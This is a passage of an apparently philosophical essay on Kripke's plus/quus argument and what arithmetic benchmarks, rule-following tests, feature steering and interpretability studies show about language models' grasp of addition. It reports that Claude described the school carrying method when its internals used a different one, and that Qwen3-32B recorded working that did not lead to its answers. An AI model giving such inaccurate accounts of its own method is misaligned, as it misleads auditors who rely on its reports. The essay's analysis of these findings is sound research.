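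Qwen3-32B's main difficulty with the large-number problems was probably arithmetic with 13-digit numbers, so its low score when using its formulas doesn't show that it can't apply them to large numbers. It scored even lower, at 36.4%, when it solved the problems directly, and 45.3% when the researchers also told it which number was a, which was b and so on, but gave it no formula. Using a formula therefore made little difference. The researchers had also switched off the long written reasoning that Qwen3 models can do.

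Barman and colleagues gave smaller models some easier problems that needed only addition or subtraction. Qwen3-8B found the right number 90.0% of the time but the right formula only 64.7% of the time. After seeing five examples, the tiny model SmolLM2-360M got 45.8% of the formulas right but only 20.0% of the numbers, so it often gave the right formula but the wrong number. In this test a formula had to match the answer key exactly, so a model could lose marks for writing b + a instead of a + b.

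### Following a supplied rule

To test recursion, the researchers gave models a rule for column addition and asked them to write down where they were after every step. Each step takes the last digit off both numbers, adds those two digits and any carried 1, and puts the last digit of the result at the front of the answer. This is how it works for 95 + 17:

| | First number | Second number | Carry | Answer so far |
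|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 95 | 17 | 0 | |
| After one step | 9 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| After two steps | 0 | 0 | 1 | 12 |

There are no digits left to add, so the carried 1 goes at the front and the answer is 112.

Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 sums right when the numbers had five digits, and 39 of 100 when they had 35. Llama-3.1-70B, a larger open model from Meta, fell from 82 to 0. The steps were worse than the answers. Only 24 of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct five-digit sums came with a correct record of the steps. (An appendix reports that even a more lenient check found no correct records, which is hard to reconcile with the 24.)

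In one sum, 55,900 + 40,560, Qwen3-32B shortened both numbers correctly at every step, but it put a 0 at the front of the answer each time, whatever the digits added up to. Its steps led to 100,000, but it then gave the correct answer, 96,460.

Oddly, the rule still seemed to help Qwen3-32B. With 35-digit numbers, the model scored 39% with the rule, 26% when it had to give only the answer, and 14% when it worked through the sum in its own way. Perhaps copying out the numbers as they got shorter helped it keep track of its position in the sum. Most of the other models did worse with the rule than without it.

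The geometry test also supplied the rule. It had 500 yes-or-no questions, such as whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the step from the first point to the third is a multiple of the step from the first to the second. For (1, 1), (3, 2) and (7, 4), the steps are (6, 3) and (2, 1), so the multiple is 3 and the answer is yes. If the last point were (7, 5), the longer step would be (6, 4), which isn't a multiple of (2, 1). Barman and colleagues checked the working behind every correct answer:

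| Model | Correct answer | Correct answer and sound working |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.2% | 64.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.0% | 61.6% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 57.4% | 17.6% |

Guessing would score 50%, so OLMo's 57.4% is only slightly better than chance, and its working confirms that it mostly wasn't applying the rule. When Qwen3-32B answered correctly, its working was almost always sound. A correct answer from Qwen3-32B is therefore much better evidence that the model applied the rule than one from OLMo, and we can only tell this by reading the working.

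The same rule applies to points with more than two coordinates. As the number of coordinates rose from 4 to 4,096, the share of questions that Llama-3.1-70B answered correctly with sound working fell from 95% to 55%. OLMo's share fell from 55% to 5%, although about half of its yes-or-no answers were right at every size. Each size had only 20 questions, so these percentages are rough.

### Adding with letters

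In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models add by following a rule. They first replaced the digits 0 to 9 with the letters u, d, a, i, h, v, e, y, r and c, so that 19 + 19 = 38 became dc + dc = ir. The prompt explained how to add any two letters and gave two worked examples. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 99.8% of sums right with digits but 7.5% with letters.

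The paper's summary reports accuracy of at most 7.5% with letters, but its full results include higher scores. GPT-4o got 9.6% and DeepSeek-V3 got 16.1%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote out long reasoning before answering, got 56.0%. So the letters make the task much harder, but a model that reasons at length can still often solve it.

Yan and colleagues also checked whether models gave the right answer to both A + B and B + A. Some of the smaller models got one right and the other wrong in about 20% of pairs, which the researchers take as evidence that these models haven't grasped addition. But ordinary mistakes would also produce such mismatches. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the smaller models, got 83% of sums right. If its mistakes on the two sums were independent, it would get exactly one of them right in 28% of pairs (2 × 0.83 × 0.17). To show a problem with order, the researchers would need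 to find more mismatches than that.

Lastly, Yan and colleagues checked whether accuracy falls steadily as numbers get longer. Many models got worse at four to six digits and then better at eight to ten. The researchers conclude that the models rely on patterns for particular lengths. They may be right, but Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, found a simpler cause for a similar pattern in GPT-5, which did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three. GPT-5 receives a number in groups of three digits, starting from the left, so 1234567 arrives as 123, 456 and 7. An incomplete group at the end seems to make it harder for the model to line up the columns.

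### Does the argument about quus predict these failures?

Kripke's plus/quus argument applies even to someone who has never made a mistake in addition, because a perfect record also fits a function that differs from addition for numbers larger than any they have added. The argument therefore doesn't predict how well anyone will add, although Barman and colleagues say that a model that has learned only the patterns in its training data will fail on longer numbers "as the plus/quus problem predicts". Qwen3-32B's failures at 35 digits don't support the argument, and a pocket calculator's success doesn't count against it.

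The new tests cannot resolve the sceptic's doubt either, because 214 pairs of word problems are still a finite set. Barman and colleagues make the same criticism of earlier tests, which they say only show mastery of "another finite extension of uses".

Lewis, Ghani and colleagues (2025), in *Filter Equivariant Functions*, are more explicit about what a tester has to assume. Suppose a function turns the list [2, 3] into [3, 2]. We would expect it to reverse [2, 4, 3] too, giving [3, 4, 2], but a quus-like function could leave [2, 4, 3] unchanged. They suggest requiring that deleting an item before applying the function give the same result as deleting it afterwards. Deleting the 4 from [3, 4, 2] gives [3, 2], as required, but deleting it from [2, 4, 3] gives [2, 3], so the quus-like function fails. If we also assume that the function ignores what the items are, the original example determines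 what it does to every list. Lewis and colleagues admit that a sceptic could question these requirements too.

Testers can set aside Kripke's sceptic, as teachers do when they mark homework. The results are then ordinary evidence about how reliably certain models add, follow instructions and use formulas. A company that wants to use a model for payroll needs this evidence, and Kripke's argument doesn't affect its strength.

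### Slips and sudden failures

This evidence can also help us tell whether a model adds but sometimes makes mistakes, or has learned something that stops working beyond a certain point. Barman and colleagues expect a model that has the rule to get gradually worse as the numbers get longer, and a model without it to fail suddenly.

By that standard, Qwen3-32B does rather well. A 35-digit sum has as many columns as seven five-digit sums. If the model gets 90% of five-digit sums right and is no more likely to make a mistake in each column of a longer sum, it should get about 48% of 35-digit sums right (0.9<sup>7</sup>). It got 39%, so a constant error rate per column accounts for most of the fall. The same calculation for Llama-3.1-70B gives 25%, but the model got none right, so longer numbers must have caused it further trouble.

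Barman and colleagues found clearer cases of sudden failure in small models that they trained on addition themselves. Training the models made the test better in one respect, because they knew the longest numbers in the training data. After they trained the smallest Qwen3 model on numbers of up to 20 digits, it got 76% of new sums of that size right, but none of the sums with 21 or 22 digits. Slips can't explain that drop, and the network had a limit at 20 digits much as quus has one at 57.

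Another copy, trained with labels that marked each digit's column, got 73% of sums right at 21 or 22 digits and 34% at 23 or 24. The labels contain no information about carrying, so the first copy probably failed partly because it had trouble lining up the columns.

Bie and colleagues at Google found a different pattern in larger models. They asked GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, among others, to add numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. All the models got worse as the numbers got longer. Two kinds of mistake explained 63% of GPT-5's errors, 88% of Claude's and 92% of Gemini's. In one, the model misaligned the numbers and added the wrong digits together. In the other, it carried 1 from a column that added up to 9 or failed to carry 1 from a column that added up to 10.

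The models usually carried correctly when a column added up to 15 or 17, unlike Smith, who always forgets to carry. Their borderline mistakes looked roughly like independent accidents, though more so in some models than in others. Addition with occasional slips explains these results much better than a rule like skaddition would.

Borderline carries are hard because a model that writes only the answer has to start with the leftmost digit, whereas people add from right to left. If the next column adds up to 9, a 1 carried into it would make 10 and change that first digit, so the model has to account for the columns further right before it writes anything.

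### Would a person do better without paper?

Hu, Tang and colleagues write in *Case-Based or Rule-Based* (2024) that people can easily learn the rules of addition and apply them to "new problems of any length". That is plausible if people have paper and plenty of time. But if you read someone two 35-digit numbers aloud, they will forget most of the digits before they can start adding.

A model that has to answer at once is in a slightly better position, because it can look back at the question. The closest equivalent for a person would be to see both numbers in print and write the answer in ink, from left to right, with no working. None of these studies tested people this way, so we don't know how well they would do. Someone who got each column right 99% of the time would get a whole 35-digit sum right about 70% of the time, compared with 26% for Qwen3-32B.

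Millière and Rathkopf describe a student who can't solve a problem in their head but solves it at once with pen and paper, and so had the competence all along. Barman and colleagues found a similar effect when they gave Llama-3.1-8B rules made up of one to five simple operations, such as doubling and adding. The model got 27.5% of the numerical answers right when it could write only the answer, and 97.2% when it wrote down the result of each operation, so the lower score doesn't show that it doesn't understand doubling.

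In the recursion test, though, the model had room to write down every step, so a lack of working space doesn't excuse its mistakes. Qwen3-32B removed the last digits correctly in more than 99.9% of steps, but it recorded the right carry in only 49.4%, about what it would have got by always writing the same digit. A teacher who saw this pattern in a pupil's work would conclude that the pupil wasn't using the method.

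Firestone argues that comparisons between people and machines should respect the distinction between competence and performance, and so give both a fair chance. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that people in experiments often get instructions and practice when models get neither. This difference mattered in an older dispute about grammar. Researchers had found that people were better than language models at sentences such as "The keys that the guard beside the doors carries are heavy", which require matching "keys" with "are" and "guard" with "carries". But the people had received training and feedback, while the models had no preparation. When Andrew Lampinen (2024) put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with more nesting than the people had faced.

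This criticism applies less to Yan and colleagues' test with letters, because their prompt included worked examples. But the test may have demanded something else that models find hard. Millière and Rathkopf describe a similar dispute about puzzles such as "ABC is to ABE as MNO is to what?" Models did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled puzzles require counting along the new alphabet, which models do badly without a way to run code. A model could therefore fail these puzzles because it counts badly, even if it can reason by analogy.

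*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns against the double standard of ignoring people's slips when we judge their competence but expecting a network to be nearly perfect. But if we blamed every failure on the test conditions, no result could count against a model. A tester can avoid both mistakes by identifying the supposed obstacle and removing it. The model probably had the competence if it does well once it can write out its working or once we separate the digits, and probably lacked it if it keeps failing after we have removed every obstacle we can think of.

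### Right answers by another method

When Qwen3-32B recorded steps that led to 100,000 and then answered 96,460, it must have found the answer another way. Across all the lengths, only 28 of its 594 correct sums matched the result of the steps it had recorded. Barman and colleagues are right that these correct sums don't show that the model applied the supplied rule, but it is less clear that they show a weaker grasp of addition.

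People often add without using columns. To work out 98 + 57, many would add 100 to 57 and take away 2, and a shopkeeper might use an abacus. We don't think they understand addition less well than someone who writes out the carries. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the mistake of dismissing a method because people don't use it. They think a method should be judged by whether it is general. A model with an unfamiliar method that worked for new numbers would be competent at addition, but a model that looked up every answer in a table of memorised sums wouldn't be, because it couldn't do a sum that wasn't in the table.

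So we should judge whether Qwen3-32B adds correctly separately from whether it follows this procedure. It is fairly good at adding five-digit numbers and poor at adding 35-digit ones, and it is very bad at carrying out the procedure on request. That last failure may not matter if you only need the total, but it matters a great deal if you are an auditor who reads the working to check the total, because the working would mislead you.

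Harding and Sharadin's *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* defines capability in a way that separates these questions. Roughly, a model is able to do something if there are conditions in which it reliably succeeds when it tries. A model counts as trying to add if that is the best explanation of its output, so the definition doesn't assume that models have intentions. We can test the explanation by changing the question. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it was trying to add, its answer should change when we replace 23 with 24, and stay the same when we replace "+" with "plus". If the user had told the model to answer 57 to every question, it would still output 57 after we changed the 23, so its correct answer to the original question was a coincidence.

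By this definition, Qwen3-32B can probably add five-digit numbers, although nobody has shown that it can follow Barman and colleagues' procedure. A model that can add only when it writes out its reasoning still counts as able to add, just as a person who needs a pencil does.

It is harder to judge a model that uses tools. In Bie and colleagues' experiment, a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could write and run short programs got nearly every sum right, and most of its few mistakes came from not using the program or from miscopying the result. Harding and Sharadin treat prompts and other surrounding software as part of the conditions, but they say that when these are very complex, the result can amount to a new model. A calculator doesn't give you the ability to add 100-digit numbers in your head, but to use it you need to know that the problem calls for addition, which is an important part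 of having the concept.

A low score doesn't necessarily show that a model lacks an ability, because the model may not have been attempting the task. Harding and Sharadin would judge the model only on answers that are best explained as attempts at the task.

### Poor adders and new theorems

Barman and colleagues tested ten modest open models, which worked without tools. Models from Google and OpenAI have won medals at international mathematics competitions, and mathematicians have used AI systems to prove new results and solve open problems, as Bie and colleagues note. Proving a new result requires applying general rules correctly to cases nobody has worked out before, so these proofs are strong evidence that an AI system can extend rules to new inputs, and Qwen3-8B's trouble with 13-digit prices doesn't weaken that evidence.

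People learn arithmetic before advanced mathematics, so we expect any mathematician to be able to do long addition. Bie and colleagues point out that AI systems don't follow this order. Models that can help with research mathematics may still drop a digit when adding two long numbers without writing out the steps. A company that plans to use a model for payroll should therefore test it on payroll sums, with the tools it will have at work, even if it can prove theorems.

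## The Golden Gate Bridge feature: do a model's internal states settle the matter?

A payroll test records only a model's answers, but researchers can also look at the numbers inside a network while it works and change them to see what happens. Finding the concept of addition or of a cat there might settle the argument about what the answers show. In May 2024, Anthropic reported finding something like millions of concepts inside one of its Claude models, and it briefly let the public talk to a version in which one of them was turned up very high.

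### Finding a feature and turning it up

Each layer of a network produces a list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Many researchers think the network uses particular directions in this space, which they call features, to represent particular things. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, give the example of furriness. The further the point lies along the furriness direction, the more strongly the network represents the text as involving something furry.

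Features are hard to find because a network seems to store more of them than it has neurons, by letting their directions overlap slightly. To separate them, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild a layer's numbers from a few candidate features chosen from a very large set. They work out what each candidate stands for by looking at the texts that activate it most. The method is still disputed, partly because an autoencoder can split one feature into several or pick up a statistical accident.

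In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used this method on Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature was most active when the text mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge. According to Anthropic, it responded to mentions of the bridge in English, Japanese, Chinese and Greek, to pictures of it, and to descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF".

The researchers then tried steering, which means holding a feature at a chosen strength while the model writes, whatever the text is about. When asked about its physical form, Claude normally answered that it was an artificial intelligence and didn't have one. With the feature held at ten times its usual maximum, it answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and described its orange colour, its towers and its cables.

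Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes a steered version of Claude that anyone could use for 24 hours. If a user asked how to spend $10, it would recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll. If a user asked for a love story, it would write about a car that longed to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day. Anthropic hadn't told the model to play a part or trained it on new text.

### Did Claude misuse the name or change its meaning?

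If a model's dispositions determine what its words mean, the steered Claude's answer may have been true. Claude was disposed to apply the name "the Golden Gate Bridge" to itself, so perhaps it used the name for both itself and the bridge in San Francisco. Yet it seems obvious that Claude said something false about itself. This is Kripke's error problem again, except that Smith took years to acquire his dispositions and Claude acquired these when someone changed the feature's value.

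The rest of what the steered Claude wrote counts against a new meaning. Its bridge was orange, hung from cables and charged a toll. Someone who had started using the name for chatbots would have no reason to bring up the toll. The better explanation is that the name still meant the bridge and that Claude applied it to the wrong thing. (The advice about the toll and the love story weren't misapplications at all. They brought up the bridge when nobody had asked, but they used its name correctly.)

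A dispositionalist could say that the unsteered model's dispositions determine what the words mean, and that steering interferes with those dispositions much as alcohol interferes with a speaker's. That is plausible here because we know who interfered and how. When an unsteered model makes a mistake, nobody has intervened, so we would have to decide which of the model's own states count as interference.

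It is harder to say what the feature itself is about. It reaches its highest values only when the bridge is in the text, but it responds weakly to other things, such as similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge when the feature is active, and warns against naming features after their strongest examples. We could say that the feature is about whatever activates it, which is a strange mixture like the frog's flies-or-bees, or that it is about the bridge and most of its activity is either mistaken or too weak to count. We couldn't settle which description to choose by recording the feature's activity for longer.

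Beckmann and Queloz agree that a correlation with the bridge isn't enough. They also want the feature to help cause what the model writes about the bridge, and steering showed that it does. They then consider a further requirement, that a concept must allow for correct and incorrect uses. This requires a standard of correctness that is sufficiently independent of what seems correct to whoever is using the concept. They mention that such a standard might come from the people who assess the model or from the training that shaped it.

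### Assessment by other people

The philosopher Ulf Hlobil holds that an utterance or mental state has its content partly because others can correctly assess the speaker or thinker by certain norms. That person needn't know about the norms, just as a law can apply to people who have never heard of it. Beckmann and Queloz think models plausibly meet this condition, since people judge their answers in training and in use. On this account, Claude misapplied the name because we can correctly judge its answer by the ordinary use of "Golden Gate Bridge".

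Much depends on what "correctly" means. *Meaning Still not Normative* (Reinikainen 2020) recalls Hattiangadi's point that a standard can classify things without implying any "ought". If an amusement park sets four feet as the correct height for a ride, it doesn't follow that any child ought to be taller. Hlobil therefore has to explain what gives a standard authority over the people it is used to assess.

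Some philosophers with similar views answer that the person must have consented. Someone who plays ice hockey accepts that the referee may penalise players for spearing an opponent with a stick, even if he would like to spear one himself. Brandom compares speaking a language to taking the queen's shilling, a coin that enlisted a man in the British army whether or not he knew what accepting it meant.

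Reinikainen thinks neither way of understanding consent works. If consent is just a wish to follow the norms, the obligation comes from the wish and not from meaning, as the anti-normativists say. But if the norms of the practice determine what counts as consent, we need to know who is already subject to those norms before we can tell who has consented to them. Hlobil avoids this circle by not mentioning consent, but Reinikainen replies that this leaves the authority of the standard unexplained.

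This is a bigger problem for models than for people, because it is hard to think of anything a model does that would count as agreeing to be bound by norms. Its developers are better candidates, since they chose to offer it as an assistant that answers questions in English. That may be enough to justify marking its answers right or wrong, just as a customer can complain that a clock is slow even though the clock never agreed to keep time.

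But a standard of this kind defines what users may expect from a product and doesn't determine whether a feature inside the product is about anything. The raters who judged Claude's answers never saw the bridge feature, and they would have given the same marks to a network that produced the same sentences in some other way.

### What did training select the feature to do?

If you push the needle of a parked car's speedometer to 60 with your finger, it shows the wrong speed. The reading is wrong whether or not anyone assesses it, because the needle is there to show the car's speed. An engineer gave the needle that job, but selection can give something a job without an engineer. *The Vector Grounding Problem* uses the example of neurons in V1, a part of the brain that processes vision. Natural selection favoured these neurons because their activity went with edges in front of the animal, so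 their function is to detect edges, and firing when there is no edge is an error.

Mollo and Millière think that training can do the same for the internal states of a network. Roughly, a state represents cats if it carries information about cats and training kept it for that reason. The state doesn't have to be right most of the time. An animal may often react to predators that aren't there, because a false alarm does it much less harm than a missed predator. If the bridge feature has the function of representing the bridge, then turning it up when nobody had mentioned the bridge was like pushing the needle.

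It isn't clear, though, that training selects features for tracking things in the world. If a blogger always calls her ferret "my cat", the first stage of training rewards the network for predicting that mistake, as it does with the careless pupil's homework. That training will strengthen a feature that makes the network predict the word "cat" where there is no cat. This is an error if the feature's function is to track cats, but not if its function is to predict text. Beckmann and Queloz themselves say that a model will never learn a distinction that doesn't help it predict the next token.

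Mollo and Millière mostly accept this about the first stage. They think predicting the next token is too closed a task to connect words with things, unless it gives the network some further function that depends on the world. Their best example is the board game Othello. A network trained only on written records of moves developed internal states that track the position of the pieces. In records of legal games, predicting the text well is nearly the same as tracking the board well. For cats, predicting the text and tracking the facts diverge much more often, because people's writing about them contains mistakes, jokes and lies.

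For most words, *The Vector Grounding Problem* relies on an argument about feedback from raters, which a later post by the same writers calls their most straightforward. The argument is that states that help the model produce true answers survive training on this feedback because they carry information that matters for truth. A rater who asks whether a ferret is a cat will penalize a yes, which gives some reason to count the feature's response to the blog as a mistake.

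The argument is weaker for features that the raters' questions never involved. If no rater ever scored an answer about the Golden Gate Bridge, the ratings don't seem to have selected the bridge feature for any particular function. Mollo and Millière could reply that the ratings preserved a whole system for producing true answers, and that this system includes the feature. Similarly, an immune system can have the function of fighting a virus that neither it nor its ancestors ever encountered. This reply seems reasonable, but it makes the function of any single feature rather vague.

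Mollo and Millière also warn that a network's states may not match human concepts. A state could track something we have no word for but that was useful for prediction or reward. It could then have a function, and sometimes fail to perform it, without being about cats or bridges.

### Identical networks with different histories

The selection account can also, oddly, judge two identical networks differently. Suppose developers train a network by rewarding correct sums, but stop before it has learned to carry. A publisher trains another network to imitate pupils who forget to carry. By coincidence, the two networks end up with the same weights, and both answer 28 when asked for 19 + 19. According to the selection account, only the developers' network has made a mistake, because the publisher's network was trained to answer as those pupils would.

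You couldn't tell these networks apart by testing their answers or by mapping everything that goes on inside them. You would need to see the training records. Some people will think this refutes the account. They would say that a difference in the past can't affect what the networks' states are about if it changes nothing about how the networks work now. But anyone who agrees with Burge has already accepted something similar, since the arthritis patient has the same inner life in two communities and different thoughts in each. We also draw this kind of distinction between ordinary objects, as when we call a perfect copy of a banknote a forgery because of where it came from.

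Whichever view is right, a company that needs payroll software should reject both networks. We can use the history only to decide whether to call the answer a malfunction.

### How networks add

Addition is a good test of what internal evidence can establish, because we know the correct answers and researchers have traced how several networks reach theirs. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch, Mueller and Belinkov describe the networks' method as "a bag of heuristics", or rules of thumb. The networks don't seem to add in columns as pupils do.

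*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Some of the model's features estimate the rough size of the answer, while others determine its last digit. A review of the paper likens the last-digit features to a lookup table. One of them responds to numbers ending in 6 and 9 and favours answers ending in 5. Combined with an estimate in the nineties, a last digit of 5 gives 95.

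When asked how it had got the answer, Claude described the method taught in schools, in which you add 6 and 9, write the 5 and carry the 1. Anthropic found no sign that the network had done this. Claude had described a correct way to add, but not the way it had added. People often can't say how they do mental arithmetic either, so this doesn't show that Claude lacks the concept. But testers can't rely on a model's own description to find out which method it used.

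Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month is six months after August. August is the eighth month, so the network adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and its later layers turn 14 into February. It does this even though it represents the months in a circle, like the hours on a clock, and could in principle move six places round. To check that the network adds, the researchers copied part of its activity from the sum 6 + 8 into other questions about months. The network then answered February about as reliably as it normally answered such questions.

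Much of the adding depends on just 28 neurons in one layer. The network represents a total by its position in several repeating cycles, as you could identify a day by its place in the week and in the month. The table shows the positions of three totals, with each cycle starting at 0.

| Length of cycle | 14 | 24 | 114 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 20 | 14 | 4 | 14 |
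| 50 | 14 | 24 | 14 |
| 100 | 14 | 24 | 14 |

The longer cycles distinguish 14 from 24, but none of them distinguishes 14 from 114. When the researchers copied activity the other way, from the question about August into an ordinary sum, both 14 and 114 became more likely outputs. They suggest that the network doesn't represent the hundreds when it works with months because those calculations never require them.

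They also looked at questions the network got wrong, such as which month is twenty months after October. When they copied activity from these questions into ordinary sums, the network gave the correct total (10 + 20 = 30 for the October question) in 63% of cases. In those cases, it had added correctly but then failed to turn the total into the right month, which is June for the October question.

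Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied a different kind of mistake. They gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. In 123 + 392 + 136, for example, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so before it writes the first digit the network has to allow for this amount coming into the hundreds column:

> 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51

The correct carry is the whole-number part, 1. Wen and colleagues propose that the network estimates this amount with a small random error. An error of 0.03 doesn't change the carry at 1.51, but at 1.98 it can push the estimate past 2, so the digit comes out one too high. This would explain why Bie and colleagues found so many mistakes with borderline carries in larger models.

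Wen and colleagues also trained simple decoders that could read the correct digit from the network's last layer, even in sums where the network output the wrong one. They corrected many of the mistakes by checking decoded values against one another.

### Do these mechanisms favour one rule over another?

A model's internal states do settle the matter if we are choosing between ordinary explanations. Llama might have an odd concept of "months after", or it might have the usual one and sometimes get the month wrong. Finding the total of 30 inside the network is good evidence for the second explanation. Similarly, if Wen and colleagues are right, Qwen's answers are off by one because it tracks the right quantity imprecisely, not because it follows a rule like skaddition. This would be much harder to tell from the answers alone. Horwich, who wants to explain everything a speaker does with a word,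 should welcome this evidence.

Kripke's sceptic can treat all of this as more facts about the model's dispositions. A state that records a total only by its position in those six cycles fits addition, but it also fits a function that adds and then drops the hundreds, so that 60 + 54 comes to 14. If we reply that Llama usually includes the hundreds in ordinary sums, the sceptic will answer that this is one more fact about what the network does, and will ask why it shows that the 14 was wrong.

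Researchers don't need to answer the sceptic, but they do need to know the right answers before they start. Wen and colleagues call the random error "noise" because it takes the network away from the correct carry, but we could also describe it as part of the rule the network follows, as we could with Smith's dropped carries. Interpreting the decoders also requires knowing the right answers. One kind reads the correct digit from the network's activity and another reads the digit the network will output, and both succeed on the same activity. The researchers know which digit is correct because they did the sum themselves.

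### A machine that looks up every answer

Internal evidence might still matter even if it can't determine which responses are correct. Many philosophers think that no number of correct responses is enough for understanding, and they often cite a thought experiment that Ned Block published in 1981. As Millière and Buckner describe it in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, a very large and clever team spends a very long time writing the best reply to anything a judge could say, and stores all the replies in a machine. The machine finds the judge's words in its memory and prints the matching reply. Its conversation is indistinguishable from an adult's, yet most philosophers deny that it is intelligent, because it only looks up replies.

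We could, in principle, turn a language model into one of these machines. The network we considered when discussing Kripke had about 10<sup>5000</sup> possible inputs. Suppose we set the software to always pick the most probable token, write down the network's reply to each input, and throw the network away. The resulting table would get the same score as the network on any test that recorded only answers. If you think the network may have understood "plus" and the table doesn't, you must think understanding depends on something besides responses.

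A behaviourist, who thinks that understanding consists in what a system does or would do, can reply that nobody could build the table. The observable universe has only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms, far too few to store 10<sup>5000</sup> rows. Anything that fits in a data centre and answers such a wide range of questions must use a more compact method than listing the answers, and our intuitions about an impossible machine may not be reliable.

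This is a good reason to treat a wide range of correct answers as evidence of understanding, but it doesn't show that understanding consists of giving correct answers. The answers count as evidence because we can infer from them that the system has a better method than looking things up, which suggests that the method matters, as Block thought.

A bolder behaviourist would say that the machine does understand. If you learned that a friend of thirty years worked this way, you might conclude that you had been wrong about what understanding requires, rather than that the two of you had never had a conversation. Block's machine would also have conceptual competence as we have defined it, because it can use "plus" correctly across any range of cases we like. Those who deny that it understands "plus" think understanding requires more than that ability.

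AI researchers have a more practical version of this disagreement. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute says we want "the right answer for the right reason" so that we can trust these systems. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI thinks it is more productive to talk about what models can do. Bubeck's approach works well for a mathematical proof, which someone can check line by line regardless of how the model found it. Mitchell's concern matters more when nobody will check the answer, because we then have to predict how the model will do on new questions, and knowing its method helps.

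A real model can also work like Block's machine on some questions and not on others. If a test's questions and answers appeared in its training text, it may have memorised them. Beckmann and Queloz describe networks that seem only to memorise their training examples for a long time, then suddenly start to answer new questions well. This change, known as grokking, typically makes the network simpler inside. A test that used only the training examples could miss it, because the network would get those right before and after. A behaviourist can fairly point out that new questions reveal the change without our looking inside the network.

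Even those who side with Block need a standard of correctness from outside the machine. Suppose a member of the team typed 28 next to "19 + 19". The entry is a mistake because the team was supposed to store correct answers and 28 isn't the sum. It would be just as wrong if the machine had calculated it.
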